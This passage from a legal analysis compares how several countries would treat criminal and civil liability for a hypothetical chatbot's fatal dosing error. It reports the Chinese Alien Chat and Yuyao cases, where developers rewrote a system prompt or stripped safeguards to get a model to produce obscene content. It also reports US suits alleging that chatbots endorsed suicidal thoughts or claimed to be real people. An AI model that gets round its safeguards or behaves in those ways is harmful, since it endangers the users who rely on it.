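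Negligence is the exception in criminal law, even in the stricter countries. Under section 15 of Germany's *Criminal Code* (1998), only intentional conduct is a crime unless the law "expressly provides" for negligence. It does so for killing (section 222) and injuring (section 229), but not for damaging property or getting into someone else's computer. If a developer's carelessness lets an AI agent break into a hospital's network and delete files, the developer has not committed the German offences of breaking into a computer or deleting data. But if a patient dies as a result, somebody may be guilty of negligent homicide.

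### What the prosecutor has to prove

Gless, Silverman and Weigend (2016) explain the German rules on criminal negligence in *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?*, an article on self-driving cars. Broadly, the accused must have breached a duty of care, and the harm must have been foreseeable and preventable with proper care. It must also be fair to attribute the harm to the accused. Other countries arrange these elements differently, but their courts ask similar questions.

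The duty is usually the easiest part to establish. Before selling a product in Germany, a producer must test it adequately and ensure it meets current scientific and technical standards. German courts developed most of these rules in civil cases and later applied them in criminal law. The company in the Lyon example offers the public a chatbot that answers questions about medicines, so it clearly owes its users some care. Whether a particular employee also owes them care depends on her job.

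A German court decides whether the accused breached the duty by comparing her with a careful person in the same profession and situation. Kızılırmak (2025), in *Criminal Liability in Offenses Involving Autonomous Systems Driven by Artificial Intelligence*, explains that this comparison sets a minimum, and that most German scholars also expect people to use any special knowledge they have. For example, a programmer who discovers that her company's language model gives out state secrets cannot simply carry on with her own tasks. Inexperience is a poor excuse, because it is careless to take on a dangerous job without the skill for it. Two students who launched a dosing chatbot could not defend themselves by saying they knew nothing about medicine.

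In version A, industry standards would help the court decide whether careful developers test for dosing errors, although Kızılırmak notes that a company can meet such standards and still be negligent. In version B, the court would have to decide whether a careful manager who had read the test report would have released the model.

The harm must also have been foreseeable. Gless and colleagues give the example of a person who touches a wire secretly connected to a bomb. She is not negligent, because she had no reason to suspect anything. But the accused need not have foreseen every step. German courts generally ask only whether the final result was foreseeable, unless the chain of events was so unusual that nobody could have expected it. No developer can predict which user will get a wrong dose or what that dose will be, but it is not unusual for a chatbot to make a mistake about a medicine,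 or for a wrong dose to kill.

It is harder to prove that taking care would have prevented the harm. In 1957 Germany's highest criminal court, the Federal Court of Justice, held that a lorry driver who had overtaken a cyclist too closely was not responsible for the cyclist's death. The cyclist was so drunk, the court reasoned, that he might have fallen under the wheels even if the driver had left enough room. Some German scholars disagree and would convict anyone whose carelessness clearly increased the risk.

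The court's approach could defeat a prosecution in version A. Suppose the untested model had the same error rate as the one in version B, 3 in every 10,000 conversations. A test of 1,000 dosing conversations would have had only a 26% chance of finding even one error. Unless careful developers run much larger tests, the company can argue that testing would probably have found nothing. The prosecutor would also have to show that the company would have acted on an error if it had found one, and that this action would have saved this user.

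Finally, the death must be attributable to the accused. As in the United States, another person's crime can break that link, for example when an arsonist sets fire to the hospital where a careless driver's victim is being treated. A victim's own decision can also break it if he understood the danger. The man in Lyon trusted the answer, so he did not knowingly take a risk. But if a user wanted to get high and ignored the chatbot's warning that the amount could kill him, his decision could break the link.

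### The duty to recall a dangerous product

A producer's duties continue after the sale. The leading German case concerned a spray for leather. From 1980, customers reported breathing problems, some life-threatening, after using it. In May 1981 the managing directors met and decided to improve the warnings on the cans but not to recall the spray, and more people fell ill. The Federal Court of Justice largely upheld the directors' convictions in 1990. They were guilty of negligent bodily harm for injuries before the meeting and of intentional bodily harm for those after it.

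Nobody identified the ingredient that made people ill, but the court accepted that the spray was the cause because it could rule out the other plausible explanations. Scholars still dispute this reasoning. If courts follow it, a prosecutor would not have to explain why a model produced a wrong dose, which even its developers may not know. According to Kızılırmak, the court also treated a mere suspicion of serious danger as enough to trigger the duty to protect customers. A director could not excuse himself by saying that the others would have outvoted him.

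Failing to recall a product is an omission, and under section 13 of the German criminal code an omission is a crime only if the accused was "legally responsible for ensuring that the result does not occur". Producers have this responsibility because they created the danger, even if they did so lawfully. Gless and colleagues point out that managers can therefore commit a crime by ignoring reports of accidents involving a product their company launched legally.

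Japan has applied a similar duty to a regulator. According to the Supreme Court's *Details of 2005 (A) 947* (2015), a health ministry official was guilty of professional negligence for allowing blood products that could carry HIV to remain on sale and in use. He had a duty to consult other parts of the ministry where necessary and to press the people concerned to act.

A hosted model is far easier to recall than thousands of cans of spray, because the company can switch it off, or block questions about doses, for every user at once. A manager who knew of a deadly fault would therefore have little excuse for waiting.

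### Six countries compared

Suppose that the same death happened in each of these countries. The table shows the main offence that a prosecutor would consider.

| Country and offence | How careless an individual must have been | Maximum prison sentence | Can a court convict the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Criminal Code, section 222 | Simple negligence | 5 years | No |
| Japan, Penal Code, article 211 | Simple negligence in work or a similar regular activity | 5 years | Not of this offence |
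| Italy, Penal Code, article 589 | Simple negligence | 5 years, or 7 for breaking workplace safety rules | It can penalise the company, but only if somebody broke workplace safety rules |
| France, Penal Code, articles 121-3 and 221-6 | Simple negligence if the person caused the death directly, aggravated fault if indirectly | 3 years, or 5 for deliberately breaking a specific safety rule | Yes, for simple negligence |
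| England, gross negligence manslaughter | Gross negligence | Life | Yes, of corporate manslaughter, for a gross breach |
| Canada, Criminal Code, sections 219 and 220 | A marked and substantial departure from reasonable care | Life | Yes |

Japan punishes carelessness more severely in professional work than in private life. A person who carelessly causes a death in private life normally faces only a fine, under article 210. Article 211 sets heavier penalties for carelessness in activities that a person carries out regularly and that could endanger others, which would include running a chatbot that gives medical advice. The code makes the same distinction for railways. In the version published by Japanese Law Translation, a government website, a person who negligently endangers a train can only be fined, but someone who does so in professional work can be imprisoned for up to three years.

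Italy's code defines negligence to include breaking laws, regulations or orders, as well as carelessness and lack of skill. A prosecutor could therefore rely on a breach of a safety regulation, if the regulation was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.

France's rules are the most complicated. Until 2000, French courts could convict individuals of involuntary homicide for slight and distant faults, and mayors complained of being prosecuted for accidents in their towns. Parliament then amended article 121-3. Individuals who only helped to create the situation that led to a death, or failed to prevent it, are now guilty only if they deliberately broke a specific safety duty laid down by law, or committed a serious fault that exposed others to a particularly grave risk they could not have been unaware of. Parliament did not change the rule for companies, which can still be convicted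 for simple negligence.

This distinction matters in the Lyon example because the company's employees would probably count as indirect causes of a death that followed from the user's act. In version A, an engineer who never thought about doses would have a good defence. A court could still convict the company if one of its governing bodies or representatives had been negligent on its behalf, for example by approving the launch without asking for safety tests. In version B, the manager had read about the errors and could hardly claim to be unaware of them, so the dispute would be about how grave the risk was.

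Germany has the opposite gap, because it can convict the manager but not the company. According to Gless and colleagues, German critics of corporate guilt think a company cannot act or understand that it has done wrong, so only the people in it can be blamed. The authorities can impose an administrative fine on the company if a responsible manager has committed an offence on its behalf. The limit is normally €5 million for a negligent crime, but the authorities can exceed it to take away the company's profit from the crime.

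In England, the negligence must be so bad that a jury thinks it deserves criminal punishment, and there must have been a serious and obvious risk of death. The case of Honey Rose, an optometrist, shows how much the second requirement protects people who failed to check. Rose did not look at images of a boy's eyes that showed signs of the condition that killed him five months later. The Court of Appeal quashed her manslaughter conviction in 2017 because the risk had to be obvious from what she knew at the time, not from what she would have learned by doing her job properly. Employees in version A could use the same argument about the tests they never ran. The prosecutor would have to reply that everybody in the industry already knew that chatbots make mistakes and that wrong doses can kill.

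The company may be easier to convict than an individual. Under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, an organisation is guilty if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of its duty of care. Senior managers must have played a substantial part in the breach, but no individual has to be guilty of manslaughter. The Act also covers services that a company supplies free of charge, and many chatbots are free.

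Canada's code defines criminal negligence as "wanton or reckless disregard" for other people's lives or safety. Despite the word "reckless", the courts compare the accused with a reasonable person and do not require proof that he noticed the risk. When the accused is an organisation, the prosecutor can add together what several employees or contractors did, and ask whether one person who had done all of it would have been guilty. If one engineer removed a warning about medicines and another switched off a filter, each unaware of the other's change, the company might be guilty although neither engineer was. The prosecutor must also prove that the responsible senior officers departed markedly from the care that could have prevented the offence.

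These differences do not follow the line between common-law and civil-law countries. England, a common-law country, imprisons drivers for up to five years for causing a death by careless driving, which requires only simple negligence. Its Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 makes it a crime for a business to expose the public to risk, even if nobody is hurt, unless the business proves that it did everything reasonably practicable. France and Germany are both civil-law countries, but only France convicts companies. A company's exposure in a country depends on which offences can be committed negligently, how serious the negligence must be, and whom prosecutors can charge.

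The number of offences matters most when the victim survives. If the man in Lyon had survived with permanent liver damage, German prosecutors could use section 229, which carries up to three years in prison, and Canadian prosecutors could charge criminal negligence causing bodily harm. England has no general offence of injuring someone through negligence.

### Accepting a death, or trusting that nobody will die

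A manager who knew about a danger may be guilty of more than negligence. If he accepted that somebody might die, he had conditional intent, and a German court could convict him of intentional homicide. If he saw the same danger but seriously trusted that nobody would die, he was only negligent. German lawyers call this conscious negligence, as opposed to the unconscious negligence of a person who never noticed the danger. Five years is the maximum sentence for negligent homicide and normally the minimum for intentional homicide.

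Courts rarely have direct proof that somebody accepted a risk, so they infer it from the circumstances, especially how dangerous the conduct was. In 2016 two men raced their cars through central Berlin, ignoring red lights, and one of them hit another car and killed its driver. The Federal Court of Justice upheld his murder conviction in 2020. Italian judges also had to distinguish intent from carelessness in the ThyssenKrupp case, which concerned a fatal fire at a steelworks.

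In US law, a person who knowingly took a risk can be reckless whether they accepted the result or hoped to avoid it. German law treats accepting the result as conditional intent, but someone who honestly trusted that all would be well is guilty only of negligence. *Are Programmers in or out of Control?*, Bo's chapter on self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, therefore overstates the overlap when it suggests that conditional intent would cover the situations that Americans call reckless.

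The manager in version B is probably in that position. Wrong doses were rare and not every wrong dose is fatal, so he could plausibly have trusted that nobody would die. Sachoulidou (2024), in *AI Systems and Criminal Liability*, cites the view that a general awareness that an AI system might do damage may not be enough for intent. If the manager kept the model running after reports of deaths, his claim that he trusted nobody would die would be much harder to believe, a problem the directors in the leather spray case also faced.

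The manager in the actual example would have less reason to fear a charge of intentional homicide, because the man died in France and French law has no general equivalent of conditional intent. In France, a person who causes a death by deliberately breaking a specific safety duty, without wanting anyone to die, commits an aggravated form of involuntary homicide.

### Can harm be foreseeable if the model is unpredictable?

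Developers often say that they cannot predict what a model will do. Gless and colleagues describe two opposite conclusions a court could draw from this. It could decide that the machine acted on its own and no human is responsible, or that the people behind the machine can foresee any harm because everyone knows such machines are unpredictable. The second conclusion would amount to strict liability.

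They reject the idea that no human is responsible, because the unpredictability is itself the reason for taking care. A zoo manager who lets a tiger out cannot defend himself by saying that nobody can control tigers. Kızılırmak uses the same example to limit what counts as foreseeable. People would expect the tiger to attack a few passers-by, but not to cause a plague. A self-driving car's maker should expect collisions, but not that the car's software will hack into a bank. By that standard the death in Lyon was foreseeable, since false answers are among the most familiar faults of chatbots.

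The defence is even weaker for a model of this kind, because a company that runs a chatbot usually trains it first and then leaves it unchanged until the next update. Nobody can predict a single answer with certainty, but the company can put the same question to the same model thousands of times and measure how often it goes wrong, as the testers in version B did. Much of the legal writing instead assumes a robot that keeps learning after its release, so that the machine that does the harm is no longer the one the engineers tested.

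Some errors will remain whatever the company does, so it is difficult to decide how much care the law should demand. Gless and colleagues consider several ways to limit liability. One is to treat the robot's decision like an independent person's act, which would break the causal link between the developer and the harm. They reject this because bad programming may be the real cause, and because nobody would then be criminally responsible. Another is to treat robots as an ordinary risk of life, like a falling tree. In 2016 they thought robots were still too unusual for that, but that self-driving cars might one day qualify.

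They propose adjusting the duty of care. Developers would have to use the best available knowledge and technology to build, test and monitor their products, respond to reports of harm at once, and withdraw a product if they could not fix it. If they did all that and somebody still died, the death would not be a crime, because it would result from a risk that society had accepted. The more useful the product, the more risk society should accept, so the standard would be stricter for a toy than for a car.

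This proposal works best where one can compare the harm with the benefit. Gless and colleagues note that 3,377 people died on German roads in 2014, mostly because of human error, so there would be a strong case for tolerating a self-driving car that killed fewer people per kilometre. It is much harder to count the people a chatbot has helped with their medicines, or to know what they would have done without it. The proposal would also do little to protect the manager in version B if he could easily have blocked dosing questions, because that error was within the company's control.

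Bo asks which individuals had that control. She would hold programmers responsible for risks that they could understand and foresee, and that fell within their own job, or "functional obligations". A programmer could therefore be responsible for badly designed object recognition in a car, but arguably could not foresee errors caused by other people labelling the training data wrongly. A confusing dashboard is someone else's job. If the car is hacked, the programmer's responsibility depends on whether they should have expected the attack and built in a safeguard.

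This protects junior employees from taking the blame for a whole company's failures. But it could reward a company for leaving a dangerous task out of everyone's job description. In version A, nobody may have tested for dosing errors because nobody was responsible for medical safety. The obvious one to charge would then be the manager who divided up the work or, in countries that allow it, the company. Bo's view of data also depends on what programmers knew when she was writing, and she accepts that they may have to take more care with data as they learn more about how it fails.

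Sachoulidou has broader doubts about using negligence. A court must be satisfied that the particular defendant could have foreseen the harm in the circumstances, and she argues that this is impossible if the system's own learning made the harm unpredictable. It may also be impossible to find the decisive mistake because so many people work on an AI system. She would rather leave some harm unpunished than convict someone just to hold a human responsible.

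She also does not think the idea of accepted risk solves the problem. Legislators would have to decide how much risk is acceptable before they know how dangerous the systems are, and the industry helps write the technical standards by which courts would judge it. She prefers regulation, and discusses new offences of releasing a dangerous system without adequate safeguards. Prosecutors would not have to prove that the release caused a particular injury. She acknowledges that such offences could punish too much and slow useful research.

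Another objection is that the law may discourage companies from looking for faults. The test report in version B is the best evidence against the manager, and a company that never tests has no such report. Kızılırmak raises this problem when discussing the rule that experts must use their special knowledge, and suggests that legislators should require companies to investigate the risks of their technology. A company that failed to test would then be at fault whatever the tests might have found, but a prosecutor in a homicide case would still have to link that failure to the death.

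Judges must also avoid hindsight. In 2015 a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea sucked up the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor. Kızılırmak doubts that the law could reasonably have expected the makers to foresee this at the time, but thinks a manufacturer whose product did the same today could face a negligence case. Similarly, a chatbot company that has received a credible report of a dangerous dose will find it very hard to argue that the next one was unforeseeable.

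## How have countries outside the US applied criminal law to machines and software?

In May 2026 a French appeal court convicted Airbus and Air France of involuntary homicide over the crash of flight AF447. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when ice blocked its Pitot probes, which measure airspeed. The pilots mishandled the problem and stalled the plane, which fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Both companies had known of similar incidents before the crash. A French prosecutor would consider the same offence for the death in Lyon. By contrast, prosecutors had to prove intent in two well-known software cases, one over a file-sharing program in Japan and the other over a companion chatbot in China.

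### Flight AF447

Prosecutors accused the companies of causing the deaths through carelessness, and did not need to show that anyone had accepted the risk of a crash. The case nearly failed twice. Investigating judges dropped it in 2019, other judges revived it in 2021, and a trial court acquitted both companies in April 2023, according to the timeline in the Cour d'appel de Paris' *Arrêt rendu par la cour d’appel de Paris le 21 mai 2026* (2026). Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports that the trial court found some "imprudence" but "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash.

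The appeal court found that link. In a summary of its findings, the Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026), it listed four faults at Airbus:

- The company rated the failure of the probes as "major", when a rating of "dangerous" would have allowed the authorities to ground the plane.
- It was slow to tell airlines what it knew about the risk.
- It had not introduced a new procedure for recovering from a stall, although experts thought the crew could still have saved the plane at 35,000 feet.
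- The cockpit display gave the pilots no simple message explaining the cause of the failure, which Airbus should have added after the first incidents involving three probes.

Air France had not trained its pilots for this situation and had made poor use of its crews' reports of similar incidents in 2008 and 2009. The court held that each failing had contributed to the deaths in an "indirect but certain" way, and it rejected the defence that only the pilots were to blame. In France, a company can be convicted of this offence for simple negligence, even if that negligence was only an indirect cause.

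Airbus and Air France each received the maximum fine of €225,000, a few minutes of revenue according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026). Both said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases, which reviews points of law. Airbus points out in its statement, *AF447 Flight* (2026), that the ruling contradicts the position prosecutors took at the first trial. A lawyer for the families told Reuters that a third full trial was possible.

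If the convictions stand, they will help prosecutors in AI cases. Airbus supplied a complex product to an airline, whose pilots had to cope when it failed, much as a developer supplies a model to a deployer whose customers rely on its answers. A court could ask the developer how it had rated a known fault, how quickly it had told deployers, and whether users were warned when the fault occurred. In version B of the Lyon example, the test report would matter for the same reason as the earlier probe failures. The man's decision to trust the chatbot would probably not clear the company, since even trained pilots' mistakes did not clear Airbus.

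Version A is harder to prosecute because the company had no earlier incidents to learn from. Aviation also has established systems for rating faults and reporting incidents, so a court can more easily see what a careful company would have done. Even in AF447, where investigators had recovered the flight recorders, two courts disagreed about causation. A chatbot's logs may show exactly what it told the man, but not whether better testing would have saved him.

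In September 2026 a Paris court applied the same offence to a foreign company, the Spanish airline Swiftair. The court imposed the maximum fine over the 2014 crash in the Sahel of a plane Swiftair had chartered to Air Algérie, according to allAfrica's *Crash du vol Air Algérie en 2014* (2026).

### Winny

Japan's Penal Code requires intent for every crime unless the law says otherwise, as it does for killing through carelessness. Copyright infringement and helping somebody else to infringe both require intent, so prosecutors could not rely on negligence against Isamu Kaneko, a research assistant at the University of Tokyo who wrote a program called Winny.

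In 2002, Kaneko released Winny, a free program that let people exchange files anonymously without a central server. Many used it to copy films and games. Police arrested two users for copyright infringement and, in 2004, arrested Kaneko for aiding them. The Kyoto District Court convicted him in 2006 and fined him 1.5 million yen. The Osaka High Court acquitted him in 2009, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal four to one in December 2011.

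The Osaka court had said that a person who offers software to the public aids infringement only if he encourages people to use it solely or mainly to infringe. The Supreme Court thought this too narrow. It held that the provider of a program with both legal and illegal uses can be guilty if he knows that a specific infringement is about to happen and accepts it, or if he knows and accepts that more than an exceptional few of the people who obtain the program are highly likely to use it to infringe. In both situations, somebody must then actually infringe.

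Roughly 40% of the files on the Winny network appeared to be copyrighted works shared without permission, so the judges agreed that illegal use was common. The outcome depended on Kaneko's state of mind. He had repeatedly told users not to exchange illegal files, and the majority was not satisfied that he had recognised and accepted how widespread infringement would be, although the dissenting judge thought he had.

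Japan's rule is stricter for software makers than the American law on aiding, which generally requires a purpose to help the crime. In Japan, it can be enough that the provider knew and accepted that many users would commit a crime. But the developer of a general-purpose chatbot should usually be as safe in Japan as in the United States, because only a tiny share of its users plan violence or fraud.

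A developer that hosts its own model is in one respect in a weaker position than Kaneko. Once people had downloaded Winny, he could not see what they did with it or take it back, whereas the host of a model can monitor conversations and close accounts. If its records showed that a large share of customers were using a feature for crime, and it left the feature on, it would struggle to argue that it had not accepted the result.

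### Alien Chat

Unlike Kaneko, who had warned his users against breaking the law, the makers of Alien Chat, a Chinese companion app, altered its AI model so that it would produce illegal content. A Shanghai-based company created the app with an overseas model, according to China Daily. Users paid for membership and chatted with AI characters, often about sex. Police arrested two of the people behind the app in April 2024, after a user reported it.

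In September 2025 a Chinese district court convicted two AI developers of making obscene material for profit and sentenced them to four years and 18 months in prison, respectively. They appealed, and the appeal court adjourned the first hearing in January 2026 to wait for expert opinions on the technology, as Zhang (2026) reported in *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial*. Its final ruling, on 3 December 2026, changed the offence to making and distributing obscene material for profit but left both sentences unchanged, according to 刘 (2026) in *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变*.

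The most important evidence was the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before any user types. The district court found that the defendants had written and rewritten this prompt to get past the model's moral restrictions, which let the model keep producing obscene text. Of 12,495 chats sampled from 150 paying users, 3,618 (29%) contained obscene material, according to The Star's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026). Those chats involved 141 of the 150 users. 扬子晚报's *国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判，法院改判两被告人犯制作、传播淫秽物品牟利罪，刑期未变* (2026) reports that the defendants had taken more than 3.6 million yuan in membership fees and promoted the app with a chart of popular characters and rewards for their creators.

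Officials had trouble deciding which crime this was. According to 刘, the police first investigated illegal use of an information network, then detained one defendant for making obscene material. Prosecutors eventually brought a charge of distributing it, the district court convicted for making it, and the appeal court combined the two. The distinction matters beyond pornography because "distributing" a chatbot's answers implies that the company passes on existing content, while "making" them implies that the company is their author, even though a user asked for them and no employee read them.

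A court in Yuyao, in eastern China, convicted six developers of making obscene images after they removed a model's safeguards and built a paid service that produced more than 370,000 still images. The developers argued that users had picked the characters and typed the instructions. The court held that the developers were the makers because users could act only within a framework the developers had built, and because the developers had substantial control over the output, according to 法治日报's *训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026). The six received prison terms ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months, and none appealed.

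The judge who handled the case, Zhu Zhanglin, said the defendants could not use "technological neutrality" as a defence. She also thought courts should avoid sentencing by the number of images alone, because a model can easily produce thousands. She thought they should also distinguish private chats from material that spreads publicly.

Both Chinese courts relied on the defendants' deliberate steps to defeat safeguards. Their reasoning would also cover a developer that did the same to its own model, but it applies much less clearly to one whose safeguards usually work but occasionally fail. A user who tricks a general-purpose model into writing pornography has done what the defendants did in these cases. The model's developer may have been careless, but this offence requires more than carelessness.

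China, like Japan, punishes negligent killing. Whether prosecutors must prove intent or only negligence therefore depends on the kind of harm as well as the country. If Alien Chat had told a user to take a fatal dose of a drug, Chinese prosecutors could have considered a negligence offence. For obscene text they had to prove intent, as French prosecutors must for most of the offences at issue in their case against X and its chatbot Grok.

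### New rules for automated vehicles

Courts in these cases applied offences that legislators had written for people and ordinary companies. Some countries have written new rules for self-driving cars. *Negligence Failures and Negligence Fixes* (Giannini and Kwik, 2023) compares France's reform with proposals from Singapore and the United Kingdom. Like Sachoulidou, Giannini and Kwik doubt that ordinary negligence law can always address harm caused by AI, because the harm may be unforeseeable and result from many people's mistakes.

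Britain has since turned most of its proposals into the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. In 2025 the government said it planned to have the full system running in the second half of 2027.

| | Who is protected | Who answers instead | For what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain, Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The person in the driving seat, for the way the car drives itself | The company that obtained the car's authorisation, or a licensed operator if the car needs nobody in the driving seat | Regulatory penalties if the car drives unsafely or illegally; criminal penalties for giving false safety information or withholding it |
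| France, Road Code as amended in 2021 | The driver, for offences the car commits while the system is properly in control | The manufacturer | Involuntary homicide or injury, if the prosecutor proves fault |
| Singapore, proposals of 2018 and 2021 | Nobody automatically | Whoever makes, alters or uses a dangerous program, or has it under their care | Creating a danger, or knowingly failing to take reasonable steps against one |

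Under the British Act, the protected person, called the "user-in-charge", can't be convicted of careless driving or speeding while an authorised system is driving, but she is still responsible for things like insurance and children's seat belts. If the car signals her to take over, she has a set period to do so, after which the law treats her as the driver again.

A car qualifies only if the government has authorised it, and the Act requires the safety standard to aim for at least the level of "careful and competent" human drivers. The company behind the system must then keep it safe and legal. If the system makes a mistake and kills somebody, the Act does not automatically make the company guilty of a homicide offence, though prosecutors could still consider corporate manslaughter. The new crimes mostly concern honesty. It is a crime for a company to hide safety information from the regulator,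 and a more serious crime if a death or serious injury results. It is also a crime to market a car in a way that misleads people into thinking it can drive itself.

Giannini and Kwik think offences of this kind partly solve the problem of spread-out responsibility. It is hard to connect an engineer's decision with a crash two years later, but much easier to prove that a company sent the regulator a false report. However, these offences don't catch a company that is honest but careless.

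In France, manufacturers face charges of involuntary homicide and injury, as Airbus did, and the prosecutor must still prove fault. Drivers have narrower protection than in Britain, because it applies only if they used the system according to its conditions. The British law commissions, which drafted the UK proposals, rejected that requirement because drivers would not realistically check a detailed list of terms before each journey. They preferred to require a system that will not operate where it is unsafe.

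Singapore's proposals are the only ones of the three that could cover a chatbot. A government-appointed committee drafted two offences in 2018, each with a maximum of one year in prison. The first would punish anyone who rashly, negligently or knowingly endangered others by making, altering or using a program, even if nobody was hurt. The second would punish anyone responsible for a program who knowingly failed to take reasonable steps when its output was likely to cause injury, danger or "annoyance to the public". Giannini and Kwik object that no reasonable person could foresee everything that might annoy the public. The committee worried that moving first could drive AI companies away, and Singapore left both offences out of its 2019 Penal Code reform.

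In 2021 a committee of the Singapore Academy of Law rejected the idea of making AI systems themselves criminally liable. It also suggested borrowing from workplace safety law by requiring whoever is best placed to control a system to take all reasonably practicable precautions. For a hosted chatbot, this duty would usually fall on the company running it.

### The supervisor as scapegoat

A simpler rule would require a human to watch the machine at all times and hold that person responsible if it went wrong. Giannini and Kwik think this would often make the user a scapegoat, because people's attention drifts when they watch a system that almost always works. When an alarm sounds, they need time to understand what is happening, and a crash may be only a second or two away. The law would then punish someone who was only nominally in control. Giannini and Kwik discuss the fatal Uber crash in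 Arizona as an example of how a backup driver comes to trust the machine.

They find traces of the same problem in the French reform, which protects drivers but requires them always to be ready to take over. The British commissions wanted the car to give a clear warning that the user can see and hear or feel, early enough to respond, but did not say how many seconds that should be. Giannini and Kwik recommend that regulators use experiments to set the period, and that users be required to train for a special licence. Training would also stop people from avoiding learning about the system so that they can plead ignorance later.

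The recommendation to test reaction times is the stronger of the two. Training that can teach a driver what a warning means can't make her good at watching a road for hours with nothing to do. Training could even make a conviction easier, because a court expects more of someone with a licence.

The same risk exists wherever a company relies on a person to catch a model's harmful mistakes. Suppose a hospital uses a model to suggest doses and requires a pharmacist to approve each one. If she approves 400 a day and almost all of them are right, she will probably miss a wrong one eventually. If the patient died, prosecutors in Germany or Japan, where simple negligence is enough, could charge her with negligent homicide, even though the hospital gave her a task few people could do reliably. A court could avoid that injustice by asking whether she had the time and information to catch the error,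 and whether the hospital or the developer knew that she didn't.

Rules for cars do not transfer easily to general-purpose models. A regulator can list the roads and weather in which a car may drive itself, and compare its accidents with those of human drivers. A chatbot answers questions on almost any subject, and there is no obvious human standard for all of its answers. A legislature could still copy parts of the British system, such as the offences of hiding safety information and making misleading claims. Both would be relevant in Lyon if the company had advertised its chatbot as a source of medical advice and withheld the test results.

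### Italy's Law 132

Italy has chosen a broader approach. Law 132 of 2025, which came into force on 10 October that year, required the government to write new offences for people who fail to adopt or update safety measures when they produce AI systems, put them on the market or use them professionally. The offences must cover both intent and negligence, but only where the failure creates a concrete danger to life, to public or individual safety, or to the security of the state. The law also required the government to clarify when individuals and organisations are responsible for AI-related offences, taking account of how much control they actually had over the system.

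Parliament gave the government twelve months to issue the necessary decrees, and it is unclear whether the government has done so. Until a decree creating a new offence is in force, Italian prosecutors have to use existing offences such as negligent homicide. Other parts of the law applied at once, including a new crime of spreading harmful deepfakes without the consent of the person shown, which requires intent and carries one to five years in prison.

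If an offence were written to these instructions, a prosecutor in version A would have to prove only that the company had left out a safety measure it should have taken, and that this had put people in concrete danger. She would no longer have to link the missing tests to the man's death. But if the decree required "adequate" measures without defining them, a company might not know what the law required until a court decided after an accident.

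## How does a civil claim differ from country to country?

The family of the man who died in Lyon could sue the company even if no prosecutor ever charged it. In an American court they would have to show only that simple negligence was more likely than not. If the court treated the chatbot as a product, they might not have to prove negligence at all. The European Union has adopted a no-fault rule that expressly covers software, so on paper they would have to prove even less there. American courts still attract foreign victims, mainly because of how lawyers are paid, how much evidence a company must hand over and how much money a jury can award.

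### What a claimant has to prove in the United States

Each US state has its own tort law, but the elements of a negligence claim are much the same in every state. The claimant must prove that the company owed the victim a duty of reasonable care and breached it, and that the breach caused a kind of harm the law compensates.

A duty of care is usually easy to show when a company's product hurts its own user. It is much harder to show when the user hurts somebody else, because American law doesn't normally require anyone to control another person or warn others about him. The law makes exceptions for special relationships, such as that between a psychotherapist and a patient. OpenAI relies on the general rule in the Tumbler Ridge cases and, according to Law360, in a suit over the Florida State University shooting.

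Causation requires that the harm would not have happened without the breach and that the two are closely enough connected, which usually means that a reasonable company could have foreseen the harm. The second requirement is difficult to meet in suicide cases because courts long treated suicide as the victim's own act, which broke the causal link between the breach and the death.

Most US states make manufacturers strictly liable for defects, so a product claim focuses on the product rather than the company's conduct. In California, a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once the claimant has shown that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the risks don't outweigh the benefits. A claimant can also argue that the company failed to warn of a danger that it knew about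 or that the science of the time would have revealed. That claim is close to negligence, and it fails if a warning would have made no difference.

### The suits against Character.AI and OpenAI

Megan Garcia's suit against Character Technologies produced the most detailed early ruling on these questions. Her son, Sewell Setzer, was 14 when he killed himself in February 2024, after months of conversations with characters on the company's app, Character.AI. She alleged that the app did not check users' ages or let them exclude indecent content, and that its characters insisted they were real people. She also sued the two founders and Google, which had provided the computing power.

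In the *Order* (2025) of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. Florida law imposes a duty on anyone who creates a foreseeable risk and can control it, and she held that releasing the app could meet that test. She rejected the argument that the company controlled Sewell as a hospital controls a patient. On warnings, it was enough that Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known of the danger. Conway dismissed only the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress on Garcia herself.

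Conway also allowed a claim that Google had aided the wrongdoing. Twitter had won in *Taamneh* partly because it gave terrorists the same service as everyone else, whereas Google had allegedly tailored its services to Character Technologies. Garcia relied on concerns that Google employees had raised about an earlier model. Goldman points out in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the judge could not yet consider evidence of what Google had done to correct the problems. At this stage a US judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true, so the ruling shows that such a claim is legally possible but doesn't establish what the companies did. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, along with several other families' cases, on confidential terms, before a jury had heard the evidence or an appeal court had reviewed Conway's reasoning.

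More suits have been filed against OpenAI. In February 2026 a San Francisco court combined twelve of them for pretrial proceedings, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave users information about self-harm. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) lists a case brought by the Shamblin family, who blame ChatGPT's upgrade to GPT-4o for their son's mental illness and death (McGuireWoods, *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong*, 2025).

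Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count 13 more suits filed on 13 and 14 October alone. Eight came from state attorneys general, who mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. Another concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents claimants.

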